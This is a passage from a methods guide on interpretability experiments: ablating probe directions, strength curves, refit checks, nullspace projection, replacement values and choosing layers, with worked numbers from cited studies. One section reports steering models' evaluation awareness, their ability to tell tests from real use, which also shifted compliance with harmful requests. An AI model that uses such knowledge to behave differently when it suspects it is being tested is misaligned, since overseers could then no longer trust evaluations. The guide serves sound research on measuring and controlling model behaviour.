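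A 6% component can be large or small, depending on the number of dimensions. In a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, the typical component along a random direction is 1/√4,096 of the vector's length, or 1.6%, so 6% is about four times the typical value. Removing k random directions out of d typically changes the vector by √(k/d) of its length, a fraction that grows quickly with k when d is small. In a stream of 128 numbers, removing 32 random directions changes the vector by about 50% of its length, and removing 100 changes it by about 88%.

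A direction is a poor target if the activations have an unusually small component along it, because removing that component barely changes anything and the absence of a drop is uninformative. Probe training can produce such directions by accident. Experimenters often standardise activations before training a probe, dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation. To use the probe on the original activations, they must divide its weights by the standard deviations too, which inflates the weights on coordinates that hardly vary. For example, if two uncorrelated coordinates have standard deviations of 10 and 0.1, and the probe gives each a weight of 1, the direction in the original space is (0.1, 10), which points almost entirely along the second coordinate. The variance along it is about 0.02, compared with an average of 50 along random directions.

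Jiang therefore compared the variance along each probe direction with the variance along random ones, and disregarded single-direction results where the ratio was below three. Most directions had ratios in the tens. The exception was Mamba-130M, a small pretrained model, on the Parity task. Its ratio averaged 1.0, meaning that the probe direction carried no more variance than a random one on average. Ablating it lowered accuracy by only 0.02%, but this was no evidence that the model could do without the information.

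Relative strength measures only how much an ablation changes the activations. Two ablations can change them by the same amount but affect the output very differently, so off-target KL is a better basis for matching an ablation with its controls.

### Reading a strength curve

The same ablation can look precise at one strength and destructive at another, so the experimenter should run it at several strengths and measure the target task and the unrelated tasks at each. The chance-adjusted performance drops below are invented to illustrate three possible patterns.

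| Curve | Task | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Target | 10% | 45% | 60% | 60% |
| | Unrelated | 0% | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Gradual slope | Target | 12% | 25% | 38% | 50% |
| | Unrelated | 1% | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| Collapse | Target | 2% | 8% | 55% | 95% |
| | Unrelated | 1% | 6% | 50% | 93% |

On a plateau, increasing the ablation strength no longer changes performance on the target task, so the conclusion does not depend on the exact strength. The remaining 40% of performance must come from something other than v, such as a second copy of the information or a different way of solving the problem.

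When the effect changes gradually with strength, its size depends on the strength the experimenter picked. This is a minor problem for α, because complete removal at α = 1 is a natural place to stop. The number of directions or neurons and the strength of steering have no such stopping point, so the experimenter should report the whole curve.

When the model collapses, scores on the target and on unrelated tasks fall together, so the large drop at α = 1 only shows that the model no longer works. Evidence about the target has to come from strengths below the collapse. This example has no such evidence, because the two drops are almost equal at those strengths too.

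Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026), in *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, measured such a curve for steering. They asked six models of 7 to 14 billion parameters whether syllogisms were logically valid. The models tended to accept arguments with believable conclusions and reject those with unbelievable ones, whatever the logic. To reduce this bias, the researchers trained small networks to predict what the activations would have been if the syllogism had used letters instead of nouns ("All A are B"). They then mixed the prediction into the residual stream at five or six consecutive layers:

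a′ = (1 − α)a + αâ

where a is the original activation and â the predicted one. Here α is a share between 0 and 1, unrelated to the length of the residual stream. At α = 1 the prediction would replace the activation completely, which makes this form of steering unusually close to an ablation. The share also rose from zero at the start of the syllogism to the full α at its last token, so most tokens received less than the stated strength.

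Maraia and colleagues tried ten strengths and chose the best for each model by a score that multiplies accuracy by one minus the bias, where the bias is the difference in accuracy between syllogisms whose believability matches their validity and those where the two conflict. A model with 90% accuracy and a bias of 20 points would score 72. At the chosen strengths, the average score on English syllogisms rose from 58.1 to 97.0. The side effects grew with strength:

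| Strength | Perplexity on ordinary web text |
|---|---|
| About 0.4 to 0.6, where the task score was best | Up by at most 5% |
| 0.8 and above | Up by more than 10% |

The researchers also ran a multilingual version of MMLU, and accuracy fell as the strength increased, more in factual subjects such as geography and biology than in formal logic and abstract algebra. Perplexity alone had made the best strengths for the task look safe. The researchers interpret this pattern as a sign of specificity, since the method is supposed to suppress content in favour of logical form. An experimenter who had promised to preserve factual knowledge would see it as a loss, and would have to choose α using a limit on capability loss as well as the task score. Although the values of α do not apply to directional ablation, choosing a strength only by its effect on the target carries the same risk there.

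Two studies of neuron ablation provide the equivalent of a strength curve by plotting the drop in performance against the share of neurons removed. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) looked for the coordinates of the residual stream that responded most differently to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, across 67 grammatical phenomena and seven models. They used half of the sentence pairs to find these coordinates and the other half to test the ablation. A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

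In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) ranked MLP neurons by their importance for one task, ablated the top ones, and measured accuracy on other tasks, both in the same domain (such as language or physical reasoning) and in different ones. They varied the share of neurons they ablated in Qwen2.5-32B.

| Share ablated | Kryvosheieva and colleagues: selected units | Kryvosheieva and colleagues: random units | Han and colleagues: same domain | Han and colleagues: other domains |
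|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | | | 15.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.1% | | | 18.3 | 2.0 |
| 0.5% | 5.3 | 1.0 | | |
| 1% | 7.6 | 1.7 | 29.0 | 6.2 |
| 5% | 15.2 | 12.7 | 43.0 | 16.6 |

(Drops in percentage points of accuracy.)

When Kryvosheieva and colleagues ablated 5% of the units, the drop was twice as large as at 1%, but ablating random units did 84% as much damage as ablating the selected ones. At 0.5%, ablating random units did only 18% as much. The 5% result alone would therefore have been much weaker evidence that the selected units matter more than others, even though the effect was larger.

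How specific an ablation looks also depends on whether the drops are compared as a ratio or a difference. In Qwen2.5-32B, the drop on tasks from the same domain was 12.9 times the drop on other tasks at the smallest share, 0.05%, but only 2.6 times at the largest, 5%. The difference between the two drops, however, grew from 14 points to 26. An experimenter could make specificity look high by reporting the ratio at 0.05% or the difference at 5%, so it's best to choose both the share and the comparison before seeing the results.

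### Checking whether the information is still there

No strength curve can show that the target is gone, because the ablation may have left a usable copy. The refit check tests for one directly:

1. Run the model with the ablation and save the activations at the ablated layer.
2. Train a new probe on them from scratch, in the same way as the original probe.
3. Test it on texts that neither probe has seen, and compare its accuracy with the original probe's accuracy and with chance.

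Confirming that the target is gone requires training a new probe as well as retesting the old one. In Jiang's two-coordinate example, the activation stores a fact twice, as (y, y), and only a new probe can detect the second copy.

This can happen even when real activations don't hold exact copies. Suppose the average activations for singular and plural subjects differ by (3, 4), but the second coordinate is so noisy that the probe relies on the first, with v = (1, 0). Projecting out v leaves a difference of (0, 4), which a new probe can use. Projecting out the direction of the difference itself, (0.6, 0.8), would instead remove the whole difference, because (3, 4) · (0.6, 0.8) = 5 and 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). Once the averages are equal, a logistic probe, the usual linear kind, can't do better on those texts than it would by ignoring the activations. The averages may still differ on new texts,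 so the refit check is still needed.

Jiang ran the check on small networks trained from scratch on three tasks:

- In Parity, the network reads a string of zeros and ones and must say at each position whether the number of ones so far is odd or even.
- In S3, each token is one of two ways to rearrange three objects, and the network must track which of the six possible orders they are in.
- In Dyck-2, the network reads brackets of two types and must give the current nesting depth, from 0 to 10.

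The networks had four layers and a residual stream of 128 numbers. The five architectures were the transformer, two versions of Mamba (which updates a running state instead of using attention), and two older recurrent networks, the LSTM and the GRU. Jiang trained four copies of each with different random seeds, for a total of 60 networks.

In 58 of the 60 networks, a new probe could still read the information after the ablation, with accuracy within 0.02 of its original value. On Dyck-2, probe accuracy on the transformer's first layer was 1.000 before and after. On Parity, probe accuracy on Mamba's last layer went from 0.987 to 0.988. A probe for a task with K possible answers has up to K − 1 independent directions, and removing all of them did not erase the information either.

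Despite this, the effects on the tasks were very different. Removing one direction lowered the Dyck-2 transformer's accuracy by nearly a third, while the drops on Parity and S3 were between 0% and 4.9%. The information was still there on all three tasks, so the size of the drop can't be used, as it normally would be, to judge whether a network needed it. The drop on Dyck-2 shows that the network depended on one particular way of storing the nesting depth.

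### Removing every direction a probe can find

If a new probe recovers the target, the obvious next step is to remove that probe's direction too, and to continue until no probe works. This procedure is iterative nullspace projection, which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020:

1. Train a linear probe for the target and record its direction.
2. Project that direction out of all the activations.
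3. Train a new probe on what remains.
4. Repeat until a new probe does no better than chance, or until the number of directions reaches a limit set in advance.
5. Run the model with all k recorded directions removed, and measure the drop.
6. Remove k random directions instead, and compare.

In the two-coordinate example, the first probe gives the direction (1, 0), and removing it leaves (0, y). The second gives (0, 1), and removing it leaves (0, 0), so the procedure ends at k = 2. It has also removed everything else the activation contained, so step 6 is necessary.

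In 2021, Elazar and colleagues combined this kind of erasure with a test of the model's behaviour and called the method amnesic probing. Jiang credits them with the method and adds the random subspaces of equal dimension, the comparison at a fixed k, and a refit check for every network.

The table gives the range of chance-adjusted drops over the five architectures, each averaged over four seeds. The limit was 100 directions.

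| Task | 32 probe directions | 32 random directions | All probe directions found | As many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 37–98% | 0% | 46–97% | 0–2% |
| S3 | 25–73% | 0–1% | 85–98% | 0–4% |
| Dyck-2 | 56–83% | 1–28% | 70–93% | 31–64% |

On Parity and S3, removing one direction had reduced performance by at most 4.9%, but removing all the directions found reduced it by at least 78% in nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture. Removing random directions had almost no effect. The earlier reduction was small because the ablation was too weak, not because the networks didn't use the information.

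Choosing k takes more care for Dyck-2, because every architecture reached the limit of 100 directions. That is most of a 128-dimensional space, and removing that many random directions was very destructive. For the transformer, the drop was 93% with probe directions and 59% with random ones, so much of the damage had nothing to do with nesting depth. At k = 32, the drops were 83% and 4%. The two versions of Mamba also showed clear differences at k = 32, with drops of 56% and 67% for probe directions and 3% and 1% for random ones. For the LSTM and the GRU, removing 32 random directions already caused drops of 28% and 14%, so the evidence is weaker. Using k = 32 for all five architectures also makes their results comparable.

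These results are good evidence against relying on a single direction. Several things limit what they show about whether the networks need the target.

The erasure was often incomplete. On Parity, a new probe could still read the target from the LSTM's last layer with 86% accuracy after 100 directions were removed, although the network had lost 97% of its performance above chance. The single-direction results were ambiguous because they also combined a large drop in performance with a target that was still readable. On Dyck-2, probe accuracy did not fall to chance within the limit for any architecture.

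The results on Parity and S3 also come mostly from the last layer, where the target was easiest to read. Only a normalisation step and the output layer follow it, and the output layer is itself a linear readout of the same labels. If no linear probe can recover the answer from the last layer, the output layer is unlikely to recover it either. A large drop in performance is therefore close to inevitable after a complete erasure, and is little evidence of how the network computed the answer.

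One of the four Mamba networks trained on Parity did not follow this pattern. Removing 23 directions lowered the probe's accuracy to 51.4%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, but the network still solved the task. The normalisation step is not linear, so it may have exposed information that the probe could not read. Results generally varied widely between seeds. Mamba's average drop on Parity was 46%, with a standard deviation of 40 points, so four networks are too few to draw conclusions about any one architecture.

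Evidence from pretrained models is more limited. Jiang fine-tuned two, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, and removed up to 256 of their 768 dimensions. On Parity, the drops were 71% and 89%, compared with 2% and 1% for random subspaces of the same size. On Dyck-2, Pythia's drop was 92%, but removing a random subspace also caused a 42% drop. Only 4 of 16 runs fell to chance with 256 or fewer directions removed. Both models are also very small by current standards, and larger ones may store the target in many more places.

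Iterative nullspace projection may also remove more than it needs to. Parity has only two answers, so removing a single direction is enough to make the two average activations equal, but the procedure removed an average of 66 to 100 directions, depending on the architecture. Each one can carry other information the network needs. Random subspaces control for the number of directions removed, but not for how much useful information they carry.

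Even a complete erasure removes only what a linear probe can detect. Jiang trained small nonlinear probes on the original activations, and they scored at most 0.75 points higher than linear ones at the layers that mattered most. This suggests that most of the information was linear before the ablation, but some nonlinear information could still have remained afterward. An experimenter can add a nonlinear probe to the refit check. If it succeeds, the target is still there, but a failure doesn't prove the target is gone, because another kind of probe might still detect it.

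With these limits in mind, the refit check and the drop can be read together:

| New probe after the ablation | Large drop on the task | No drop |
|---|---|---|
| Well above chance | The model depends on the removed directions, but may not need the target itself | No conclusion about the target |
| At chance | Evidence that the model needs the target in linear form at this layer, if random subspaces do little damage | Evidence that the model does not need it in that form at this layer |

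None of these outcomes shows where the computation takes place. In every pretrained model tested on Dyck-2, the layer where Jiang's probes decoded the target best differed from the layer where ablation did the most damage, so results from one layer cannot represent the whole model.

### How far the result depends on the replacement value

Kryvosheieva and colleagues repeated their 1% ablation, setting units to a mean value instead of zero. The effect of ablating the selected units hardly changed, but the effect of ablating random units more than tripled.

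| Replacement value | Selected units | Random units | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 7.6 | 1.7 | 5.9 |
| Mean | 7.9 | 5.8 | 2.1 |

(Drops in percentage points of accuracy.)

The advantage of the selected units shrank by about two thirds. The type of mean used explains much of this drop, so it is weaker evidence against the original result than it seems. The researchers calculated one average for each model and phenomenon, across all units in all layers, and assigned it to every ablated unit. In five of the seven models this average was almost zero, so mean ablation was nearly identical to zeroing the units, and the effects of the two methods across the 67 phenomena correlated at 0.988 or higher. The correlation was 0.77 for Gemma and 0.54 for GPT-2 XL, where the average was often far from zero. Most of the extra damage from random units therefore probably came from those two models,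 where the ablation forced many units to a value they would not normally have. Giving each unit its own average would have been a gentler test.

Han and colleagues compared three replacement values in Qwen2.5-32B. Their main method sets each neuron to the value it takes on a version of the same problem with a different answer, such as 86 + 16 instead of 86 + 15. They prefer this to zero because the model actually produces these values. The first number in each cell is the drop on other tasks from the same domain, and the second is the drop on tasks from other domains.

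| Domain of the ablated neurons | Alternative input | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

(Drops in percentage points of accuracy.)

All three methods support the claim that the neurons matter more within their own domain, but the measured effects differ greatly in size. Values from the alternative input caused drops up to eight times as large as the mean did. Much as with α = 2, the drops are larger because the neurons receive evidence for a wrong answer instead of no evidence. Han and colleagues also chose the neurons by estimating the effect of exactly this replacement, which gave it an advantage over the other two. The smaller drops are more relevant to how well the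 model does without the neurons. Neither zero nor the mean was consistently more damaging.

The choice between zero and mean ablation sometimes makes little difference. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), zeroing five attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B lowered performance on GSM8K by 40.6%, and mean ablation lowered it by 36.3%. The standard deviations over random samples of questions were about 6 or 7 points, so the two results are compatible. Li and Subramani reached the same conclusions with both methods.

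In other cases, the choice of replacement value determines whether the experiment finds a difference. *Thinking Sparks!* compares heads that emerged during training for reasoning with heads that the base model already had. In preliminary tests, mean ablation of either set lowered the score from about 60 to about 50, so the main experiments used zero ablation. The paper interprets a large drop only as the effect of complete removal. Still, choosing a replacement value because it separates two groups makes a difference more likely to appear, so readers also need to see the mean-ablation result, which showed none.

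The dependence is strongest when the experimenter tests whether the supposedly important part is sufficient by keeping it and replacing everything else. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), the model's prediction survived in 33% of cases when the rest was set to zero, but in only 3% when the rest took values from other inputs. Setting the rest to zero gave the higher rate partly because it also removed components that had been lowering the prediction's score. The correct word could then score higher than in the intact model, but that increase isn't evidence that the kept part is sufficient.

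The replacement value should therefore depend on the question. The experimenter can use zero to test the loss of a part's whole output, the part's own average to test the loss of what varies between texts, or a value from an alternative input to test the difference between two particular inputs. The experimenter should choose one of these in advance as the main test, run at least one other, and report all the results even if they disagree.

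When replacement values are drawn from random inputs, the experimenter should use the same draw for both measurements in a comparison. Otherwise, part of the difference between them would come from the draw. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) uses the same draw when it compares each attention head's effect in the intact model with its effect when other heads are also missing. The same precaution applies when comparing a target task with an unrelated one. The experimenter should also repeat the whole comparison with several draws, since any single one may be unusually harmful or harmless.

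## Choosing the layers

An experimenter also has to choose at which layers to ablate a direction. Removing it at one layer may change nothing even though removing it at every layer destroys the behaviour. And someone who tries many layers will find a sizeable drop somewhere even if the direction does nothing.

### One layer, a band or every layer

| Design | Question it answers | Main limitation |
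|---|---|---|
| One layer at a time | Does the rest of the model depend on the target as it stands after this layer? | Later layers can write the target again |
| Sliding band, such as layers 1–4, then 2–5 | Does any stretch of the model depend on it? | Neighbouring bands overlap, so the result cannot single out a layer |
| All layers at once | Does the behaviour depend on the direction at all? | It gives no location and usually does the most general damage |

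Sliding a band of ablated layers through the model makes the effect seem to change more gradually across layers than it does. In a 32-layer model, an eight-layer band has 25 possible positions, but neighbouring positions share seven layers, and only four bands fit without overlapping. A wider band is also a stronger ablation, so comparing widths requires control ablations of each width. Jalal-Kamali's study of clarifying questions ablated all layers at once, which suited its aim of testing whether the direction was necessary for the behaviour, rather than at which layers.

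The result also depends on whether the experimenter removes what a layer adds to the residual stream or what the stream contains after that layer. Suppose layers 10 to 13 each add 2 units along a direction v, and layer 14 uses the total.

| Ablation | Amount along v that layer 14 reads |
|---|---|
| None | 8 |
| Output of layer 11 | 6 |
| Output of layer 13 | 6 |
| Residual stream after layer 11 | 4 |
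| Residual stream after layer 13 | 0 |

Layers 10 to 13 contribute equally, but ablating the residual stream at one layer at a time would cause a larger drop at each successive layer. The drop is largest where the information is complete, which is not necessarily where the model computes it.

### One direction everywhere, or a new one at each layer

The same information may lie along different directions at different depths. Lu and colleagues (2026) therefore computed a separate direction for every layer in *The Assistant Axis*. Each direction points from the model's average activations when playing other characters to its average when answering as the default assistant.

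An experimenter can instead estimate a direction at one layer and remove it at every layer. How well this works depends on the cosine similarity c (the dot product, for directions of length one) between the removed direction and the one that carries the information at a given layer. Removal leaves √(1 − c²) of the length of the vector carrying the information. Even at c = 0.9 that is 44%, which may be enough for later layers to use.

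Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, give measured values, though for languages instead of layers. They computed the assistant direction separately in 31 languages at the middle layer of Qwen3 32B. Cosine similarity to the English direction averaged 0.743 and ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. Removing the English direction would therefore leave 41% of the corresponding difference in Spanish and 93% in Swahili. Some of the mismatch is estimation error, since two independent estimates for Swahili had a similarity of only 0.886. Before using one direction at every layer, an experimenter should compare estimates from different layers, and also two estimates from the same layer.

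Ablating a different direction at each layer can bring back a component that an earlier ablation removed. Suppose the direction is (1, 0) at layer 10 and (0.6, 0.8) at layer 11, the activation after the first ablation is (0, 1), and layer 11 adds nothing to it. The second ablation subtracts 0.8 × (0.6, 0.8) and leaves (−0.48, 0.36), which has a negative component along the first direction. Removing both directions together at layer 11 avoids this but deletes more of the activation.

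### Why ablating one layer can understate its importance

In the example with layers 10 to 13, ablating the stream after layer 11 leaves half of the information because layers 12 and 13 still write their share. In the Hydra effect, a later layer adds more than its usual share. McGrath and colleagues described the effect in July 2023 and studied it in its own right, though they note that Wang and colleagues had described "backup behaviour" in 2022.

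They found it by comparing two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is how much the layer's output raises the score of the predicted word when the model's final output step is applied to that output alone, skipping the later layers. The total effect is how much that score falls when the experimenter ablates the layer. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because an ablation also disturbs every later layer that uses the output. The two measures were also poorly correlated except in the late layers.

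To see why, McGrath and colleagues ablated one attention layer and remeasured the direct effects of all the others. When they ablated layer 18, attention layer 20 raised the predicted word's score more than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Some later MLPs, which had been lowering that score, lowered it less. Both changes hide part of the damage. For example, if layer 18 had contributed 3 units to the score, and after the ablation layer 20 added 1.5 more and the MLPs subtracted 0.5 less, the score would fall by only 1 unit.

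In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single attention heads in several families of models on ordinary text and found that this kind of repair is common but unreliable. Later parts of the model usually made up for some of the loss, but the amount varied greatly between prompts, and sometimes they overcorrected. Part of the repair came from the final normalisation step, which rescales the residual stream. If the stream is (3, 4) and an ablation removes the 3, its length falls from 5 to 4. Normalisation then makes the remaining number 25% larger than it would be without the ablation, even if no later layer has reacted.

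An experimenter can test for compensation by ablating two layers separately and then together:

interaction = drop from both − drop from the first − drop from the second

If ablating two layers separately lowers accuracy by 2 and 3 points and ablating both lowers it by 40, the interaction is 35 points, and each layer may be largely compensating when the other is missing. A positive interaction can also arise without compensation, because accuracy often stays the same until the model's margin for the correct answer runs out. Repeating the test with the log-probability of the correct answer instead of accuracy helps distinguish the two explanations.

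### Steering one layer and steering three

A study of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use, shows how much a conclusion can depend on the number of layers. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked models whether conversations came from evaluations or real use. They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random evaluation conversation as more test-like than a random real one, where guessing gives 0.5. They then steered the models along the difference between average activations on the two kinds of text.

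| Model | Layers steered | Strength (α) | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2 7B, Qwen3 8B | Best single layer | Up to 1.2 in either direction | At most 0.017 in either direction |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4, 9 and 15 | +0.8 | −0.123 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, random vector | 4, 9 and 15 | +0.8 | +0.009 |

Steering the three layers also changed Llama's rate of compliance with harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points. Nayan and colleagues conclude that the direction affects behaviour only if they steer several layers. The single-layer tests alone would have suggested that the models hardly use the direction.

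This comparison can't show that the number of layers made the difference, because the models differed too. Llama's total steering strength was also higher, at 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 if the three directions are similar, compared with at most 1.2 for the other models. To separate these explanations, one could steer each of Llama's three layers alone at 0.8, and then steer one layer at 2.4. If steering one layer at 2.4 had the same effect as steering all three at 0.8, strength would be the better explanation.

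The random control is also less reassuring than the table suggests. Without steering, Llama labelled 78.7% of evaluation conversations and 67.1% of real ones as evaluations. When Nayan and colleagues steered in the opposite direction, the gap between these rates shrank by 6.0 points with the learned direction and by 5.3 points with a random one. Llama said "evaluation" less often with the learned direction and more often with the random one, but its ability to distinguish the two kinds of conversation fell almost equally. General disturbance could therefore explain most of that loss.

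A null result from ablating a direction at one layer isn't evidence that the direction is unused. When an experiment intervenes at several layers, pushes along the same direction add up in the residual stream, but a second complete ablation removes only what the layers in between have written along that direction.

### The earliest layers

The first layers convert token identities into representations that later layers use, so damaging them tends to harm every task. Removing even one early head can do great damage, as in the GSM8K example. Researchers therefore often avoid ablating the first few layers.

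In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) excluded the first two, three or four layers from ablation and zeroed the residual-stream activations of one later layer at a time. They measured how well a model still distinguished two meanings of a word, such as a river bank and a bank that holds money. For two sentences that used the word in different senses, they calculated the cosine distance between the word's activations and the KL divergence between the model's next-token predictions.

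In GPT-2 small and Qwen2.5 32B, ablating an early unprotected layer removed almost all of the distance between activations, while ablating a late one removed only 5% to 11%. In Qwen, the share of the distance removed stayed near 100% until about layer 30 of 64, so protecting four layers was far from enough to avoid the general collapse.

In Llama 3.2 3B, how much a layer seems to matter depends on the measure. Ablating a layer reduced the distance between activations by only 4% to 14%, but it reduced the difference between predictions by 95% to 100% at every depth. The larger reduction may come partly from using KL divergence, which has no upper limit. In the final layers of the unablated Llama, it was infinite for some pairs, so even a modest disturbance could look like an almost total loss.

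A control ablation of the same size at the same layer is a better safeguard than a fixed number of protected layers. In tests on Parity, Jiang found that removing the probe direction did no more damage than removing a random one at 22 of Mamba-130M's 24 layers and at 10 of Pythia-160M's 12. Removing the probe direction did more damage only near the end of each model. Without the random directions for comparison, a small drop in performance after ablating an early layer could have been mistaken for an effect specific to the probe direction.

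Protecting early layers from ablation also means the experiment can't show anything about those layers. They may still matter. In Jiang's small transformers, for example, a probe could already recover the nesting depth from the first layer. An experimenter who starts ablating at layer 4 should say so and draw no conclusion about the earlier layers.

### Where a probe reads best and where ablation costs most

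One shortcut is to ablate at the layer where a probe predicts the target most accurately. Jiang tested this on Dyck-2, the bracket task, by fitting a probe at every layer of three fine-tuned models and ablating each layer's own probe direction.

| Model | Probe reads best | Drop at that layer | Ablation costs most | Drop at that layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | Layer 11 | 18.6 ± 3.9% | Layer 7 | 30.2 ± 19.0% |
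| Pythia-410M | Layer 22 | 3.8 ± 4.5% | Layer 9 | 21.2 ± 23.0% |
| Mamba-130M | Layer 23 | 0.7 ± 0.6% | Layer 19 | 46.3 ± 19.9% |

(Chance-adjusted drops, with the mean and standard deviation over four fine-tuned copies. Layer numbers start at 0.)

In Mamba-130M, choosing the layer by probe accuracy would have led to the wrong conclusion. The probe was 99.0% accurate at layer 23, but ablating its direction there barely reduced performance, while the same ablation at layer 19 removed nearly half of the performance above chance. These single-direction ablations measure how fragile the model is at each layer, not whether it depends on the target there.

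The gap is less certain in Pythia-160M. With only four copies, the 30.2% drop at layer 7 has a standard error of about 9.5 points, and it is the largest of 12 measurements. The probe was close to perfect from layer 6 onwards, so layer 11 was the best by a very small margin. The probe first came within half a point of its maximum between layers 6 and 10, depending on the copy, which is roughly where ablation did the most damage. In Mamba, it first did so between layers 20 and 23, still later than layer 19.

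The gap also appeared only on Dyck-2. On Parity, both peaks in Pythia-160M were at layer 11, where the drop was just 3.6 ± 6.4%, and no layer of Mamba showed a clear effect. The most fragile layer was at a fractional depth of 0.64 in Pythia-160M, 0.39 in Pythia-410M and 0.83 in Mamba-130M, so an experimenter can't use its depth in one model to locate it in another.

A layer's whole activation may determine the answer even where removing one direction from it has no effect. Jiang replaced Mamba's entire activation at layer 22, at the position where the model gives its answer, with the activation from another input. On Dyck-2, this moved the score of the other input's answer 98.4% of the way to the score it gets when the model runs on that input.

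Other measures of location disagree in similar ways. Jiang cites *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase and colleagues, 2023) as a precedent. Hase and colleagues used causal tracing, which looks for the layers where restoring a model's original activations brings back a fact it had lost. Those layers did not predict which layer was best to edit to change the fact. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) found that probes read structural properties of languages more easily in deeper layers. But the models' generated text depended most on units that responded the same way when the input's surface form changed, and less on units chosen for matching those structural properties.

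**Ties between layers.** If a probe is perfect at several layers, no single layer is best. In Jiang's four-layer Mamba networks, the software picked layer 2 in two copies and layer 3 in the other two. Ablation caused drops of 12% to 14% at layer 2 and none at layer 3. The average, about 6.5%, describes neither layer, and the apparent difference between copies only reflects how the software broke ties. Jiang solves this by taking the earliest layer where the probe is within 0.5 percentage points of its maximum, but reporting the results for every layer is better.

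**Probing one vector and ablating another.** Software can use the same layer number for two different vectors. For Pythia, the last entry in the usual list of saved activations is taken after the final normalisation step, but ablating the last layer changes the activation before that step. A Mamba layer returns its new output and the earlier residual stream separately, so an experimenter who saves only the stream gets the activation from one layer too early. In Mamba, the two vectors differed by 31% of the stream's length in the middle of the model and by more than 90% at either end. Because of this error, an earlier analysis found no fragile layer in Mamba. The 46% drop at layer 19 appeared once Jiang probed and ablated the same vector.

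Two quick tests catch the mistake. Writing the unchanged activation back into the model should leave its output exactly the same. After a complete ablation, the activation the probe reads should have a dot product of zero with the probe direction, apart from rounding error.

### The largest drop in a sweep

Suppose an experimenter ablates a direction at each of 32 layers and it has no effect at any of them. Each measured drop has a standard error of 1.5 points, as it would on a test with about 890 questions if 20% of the answers flip. If the 32 measured drops are independent and normally distributed, the largest will be on average 2.07 standard errors above zero, or about 2.07 × 1.5 = 3.1 points.

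| Layers tested | Average largest drop | Chance that at least one drop exceeds 1.96 standard errors | Value that the largest drop exceeds 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 2.5% | 2.5 points |
| 12 | 2.4 points | 26% | 3.9 points |
| 32 | 3.1 points | 56% | 4.4 points |
| 80 | 3.6 points | 87% | 4.8 points |

In real sweeps the errors are correlated, because every layer is tested on the same questions and neighbouring layers hold similar activations. If the errors of every pair of layers had a correlation of 0.5, the average largest drop over 32 layers would be 3.1 × √0.5 = 2.2 points, compared with 3.1 points for independent errors.

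Choosing the layer with the largest measured drop also distorts real effects. Suppose each measurement has a standard error of 1.5 points. If the true drop is 5 points at all 32 layers, the largest measured drop will be about 8, and chance will determine which layer has it. If one layer has a true drop of 6 points and another 5, the second will look larger 32% of the time when the errors are independent. A paper that claims one layer matters most should give confidence intervals for the differences between that layer's drop and those of the other layers.

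The same caution applies to probes, where the best layer's result can be misleading on its own. Nayan and colleagues reported both the best layer and the average over all layers for each model. In the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, the best of 41 layers had an AUROC of 0.707, while the average was 0.480, slightly worse than guessing.

One remedy is to choose the layer on one half of the questions and measure the drop on the other half. Luck in the first half then can't inflate the reported drop. With half as many questions, the standard error rises from 1.5 to 2.1 points, but swapping the halves and averaging the two results regains some precision. If the two halves give very different layers, the data don't support a claim about where the effect is located.

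The other remedy is to search the layers for the controls as well as the target. The experimenter takes, say, 99 random directions, ablates each one at all 32 layers, and records the largest drop it causes. If m of the N controls have a largest drop at least as big as the target's, the p-value is (m + 1)/(N + 1). The lowest possible p-value is 0.01 with 99 controls and 0.05 with 19. The correlation between layers needs no separate correction, since it affects the controls too.

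Jiang compared removing all the directions in each layer's probe with removing random subspaces of the same size, and reported the largest drop across the layers for each.

| Model and task | Probe directions | Random subspaces |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, Dyck-2 | 46.4% | 12.9% |
| Mamba-130M, Dyck-2 | 54.0% | 16.3% |
| Pythia-160M, S3 | 4.2% | 2.4% |
| Mamba-130M, S3 | 2.1% | 3.6% |

The Dyck-2 drops are far larger than those of the random controls, but Mamba's largest drop on S3 is smaller than the largest drop from a random control. Testing on new questions would not have revealed this, because a layer that is fragile to any disturbance will be just as fragile there, so an experimenter needs both new questions and random controls.

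### Searching over bands and thresholds together

Searches often cover more than the layer. Lu and colleagues wanted to stop models from drifting into harmful characters, so they set a lower limit τ on the activation's component along the assistant direction at each chosen layer:

h′ = h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

Activation capping raises any component below a threshold τ to τ and leaves the rest unchanged. With τ = 5, a component of 3 becomes 5 and a component of 7 stays the same. This works like the fixed-target steering rule described earlier, with τ as both the threshold and the target. Capping had a useful effect only when it was applied to several layers at once.

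They varied three settings together:

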